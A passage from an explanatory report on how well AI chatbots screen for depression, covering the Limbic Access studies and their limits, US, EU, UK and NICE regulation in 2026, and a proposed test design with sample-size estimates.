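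Jin and colleagues' study is the better test of screening, but it lost many of the people with depression, who mattered most to that test. The centre had diagnosed depression in 49 of 164 people, and only 28 of the 49 reached the analysis. Of the other 21, 12 had severe depression, two couldn't use the keyboard, and seven withdrew or had technical failures. The researchers also excluded anyone whose main diagnosis was another mental disorder, so the study can't show whether the screener misclassifies anxiety as depression.

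The largest study of patients in care is observational. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 people who used Limbic Access with 43,294 who reached the same nine services by other routes. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
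| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 min | 54.4 min |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The difference in recovery is too large to attribute to a referral form without better evidence. Patients chose their own route, and those who chose the chatbot were less severely ill on average. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity using the level of treatment each patient received, but they had no demographic data on patients who used other routes.

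Their own data suggest that much of the gap has another cause. About 3% of chatbot users didn't complete the clinical questions, and 46.9% of those who finished treatment recovered, compared with 58.7% for users who answered everything and 27.4% for other routes. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the chatbot and other routes therefore remained even when clinicians lacked the full clinical information. The 46.9% is based on only 153 people, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly 39% to 55%, is still well above 27.4%.

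Rollwage and colleagues accept that chatbot users may have been more motivated. They also cite a study in which services that adopted Limbic improved more than matched services that didn't. Patients' choice of route can't easily explain that result, though services that adopt new technology may be improving for other reasons.

Some of the benefits may have little to do with AI. The services used the questionnaire scores to book shorter assessments for simpler cases, and people who finished the clinical questions could book their own appointments. Other referral routes usually didn't collect these scores at referral. An ordinary web form with the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a booking page might have achieved many of the same benefits.

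Rollwage and colleagues treat fewer changes of treatment level as a sign of more accurate assessment. This is weak evidence, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis can stay at the same level throughout. NHS England objects more broadly, in its comments to NICE, that a chatbot could improve average outcomes by leaving more time to discuss treatment, while also causing more misdiagnoses of some conditions. It calls inferring better diagnosis from better outcomes "illogical and dangerous". NICE replied that its committee had not made that inference, and added diagnostic accuracy to the evidence it wants.

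A more useful trial compares Limbic's chatbot with and without the AI. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) reports that the trial ended in December 2024 but had no public results by July 2025. Two other recent studies address different questions. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026), Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 131 clinicians, who reported less strain and easier assessments when they had Limbic's report. An assessment can feel easier without being more accurate, especially if the report names a likely problem before the clinician meets the patient. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (2026), Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues tested Wysa's chatbot as early support for people in the referral pathway, not as a way to detect disorders.

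### Regulation in late 2026

Whether a screener counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an advisory meeting on generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices to include any product intended to diagnose a psychiatric condition. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A company could therefore need authorisation for a depression screener that runs on the same model as a general chatbot.

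US law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its recommendations. It also exempts wellness software unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026, but guidance can't change the law. A chatbot that tells patients they probably have depression would not fit either exemption.

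In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the proposed framework's two dimensions as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A screener that turns patients away by itself would rank higher on both than one that adds a score to a clinician's notes.

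The paper is a request for views and sets no rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it had drawn hundreds of comments by early November. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from a company that sells a mental health app, Moen (2026) counts 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September and finds that none is a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

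In the European Union, software that informs diagnostic decisions normally belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The United Kingdom also sorts devices by risk, and places Limbic Access in class IIa and Wysa's assistant in class I, the lowest, where manufacturers generally certify their own products. A device's class reflects its risk and doesn't show that it is more accurate than the PHQ-9.

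NICE's approval of the two chatbots is also conditional. Services may use them for three years while the companies collect evidence, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if they don't. A service could justify the cost without any evidence about diagnosis, because the health gain needed is small. NICE values a year of life in full health at £20,000, so a gain of 0.0003 of a year per referral is worth £6, close to Limbic's highest licence fee of £6.59.

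### A fair test, step by step

Two published standards, neither specific to mental health, cover most of what a fair test needs. STARD-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they test the diagnostic accuracy of an AI system. QUADAS-2 is a set of questions reviewers use to judge whether a study's design could have biased its results.

1. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers register the model version, instructions, scoring rule and both cut-offs. They choose the model's cut-off using other patients, so that its specificity should match the PHQ-9's. QUADAS-2 asks whether researchers set thresholds in advance, and STARD-AI asks them to describe the AI system in detail.
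2. They invite every eligible patient in order of arrival, at clinics like those that would use the screener. They include people with severe depression or other disorders, with a clinician on hand for emergencies. QUADAS-2 asks about consecutive enrolment, case-control sampling and inappropriate exclusions. Jin and colleagues' study does well on enrolment and badly on exclusions.
3. Each patient completes the PHQ-9 and the model's interview on the same day, in random order. Nobody gives the model the PHQ-9 score or the patient's medical record. QUADAS-C, an extension of QUADAS-2 for comparing tests, favours giving both tests to the same people.
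4. Within a few days, a trained clinician who has seen neither result gives each patient a semi-structured interview such as the SCID. A second clinician repeats some of the interviews to measure how reliable the diagnoses are. QUADAS-2 asks about blinding, the delay between tests and whether everyone had the same reference standard.
5. The researchers compare the tests patient by patient, counting the cases that only the model found and the cases that only the PHQ-9 found. They also compare false alarms and report everyone who failed to finish either test. STARD-AI asks how researchers handled missing and unclear results.
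6. They report sensitivity and specificity separately by sex, age, ethnicity and first language, and for people with no previous diagnosis or treatment. STARD-AI asks researchers to address bias and fairness.

NICE proposes a related study for Talking Therapies. It would compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who see the tool's suggested diagnoses, using an interview such as the MINI as the standard. This is the better design for a tool that advises clinicians, because it would show whether wrong suggestions mislead them. The SCID would take longer than the MINI but would be a stronger standard. A panel could settle doubtful cases by best-estimate diagnosis, provided it did not see the results of either test.

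A screener that passed a fair test would still need a trial of its effect on patients. NICE suggests a stepped-wedge trial as one option, in which clinics start using a tool at different times, usually in random order. Researchers could compare missed cases, referrals and recovery before and after each clinic starts using the tool, while allowing for changes that affect every clinic.

### The number of patients

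Suppose that the PHQ-9 finds 85% of people with depression and the model finds 90%, with equal specificity. Only the people whom one test finds and the other misses can show which is more sensitive. If D is the share of people with depression on whom the tests disagree, and d is the difference in sensitivity, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold requires roughly

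people with depression = 7.85 × D / d²

With d = 0.05 and a prevalence of 10%, this gives the following numbers.

| Disagreement among people with depression | People with depression | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the model finds everyone the PHQ-9 finds) | 157 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 314 | 3,140 |
| 22% (the tests' errors are unrelated) | 691 | 6,910 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, because both tests depend on what the same person is willing to report. That row requires 11 times as many people with depression as Jin and colleagues had. They chose their sample size to show that the screener agreed with the psychiatrists' diagnoses, which takes far fewer people than showing that it beats the PHQ-9. Giving the two tests to separate groups of patients would take about 13,700 people.

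Dropout and wrong diagnoses would raise these numbers. Jin and colleagues invited 152 people but included only 115 in the analysis. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 4,150 people to end up with 3,140. If the interview had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96, about 30% of the people it diagnosed would not have depression. The five-point difference would then appear as 3.5 points, and the study would need about 5,300 patients, assuming the tests also disagree on 10% of the people with a wrong diagnosis.

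The researchers could save money by interviewing fewer people, because someone whom both tests clear can't affect which test finds more cases. In the middle row, if both specificities were 0.85 and the tests disagreed on 10% of people without depression, at least one test would flag about 850 of the 3,140 patients. Interviewing those 850 would be enough to compare the number of cases each test found. The researchers should also interview a random sample of the people whom both tests cleared, to estimate how many cases both tests missed and to help keep the interviewers blinded. Without that sample, the interviewers would know that every patient they met had been flagged by at least one test.
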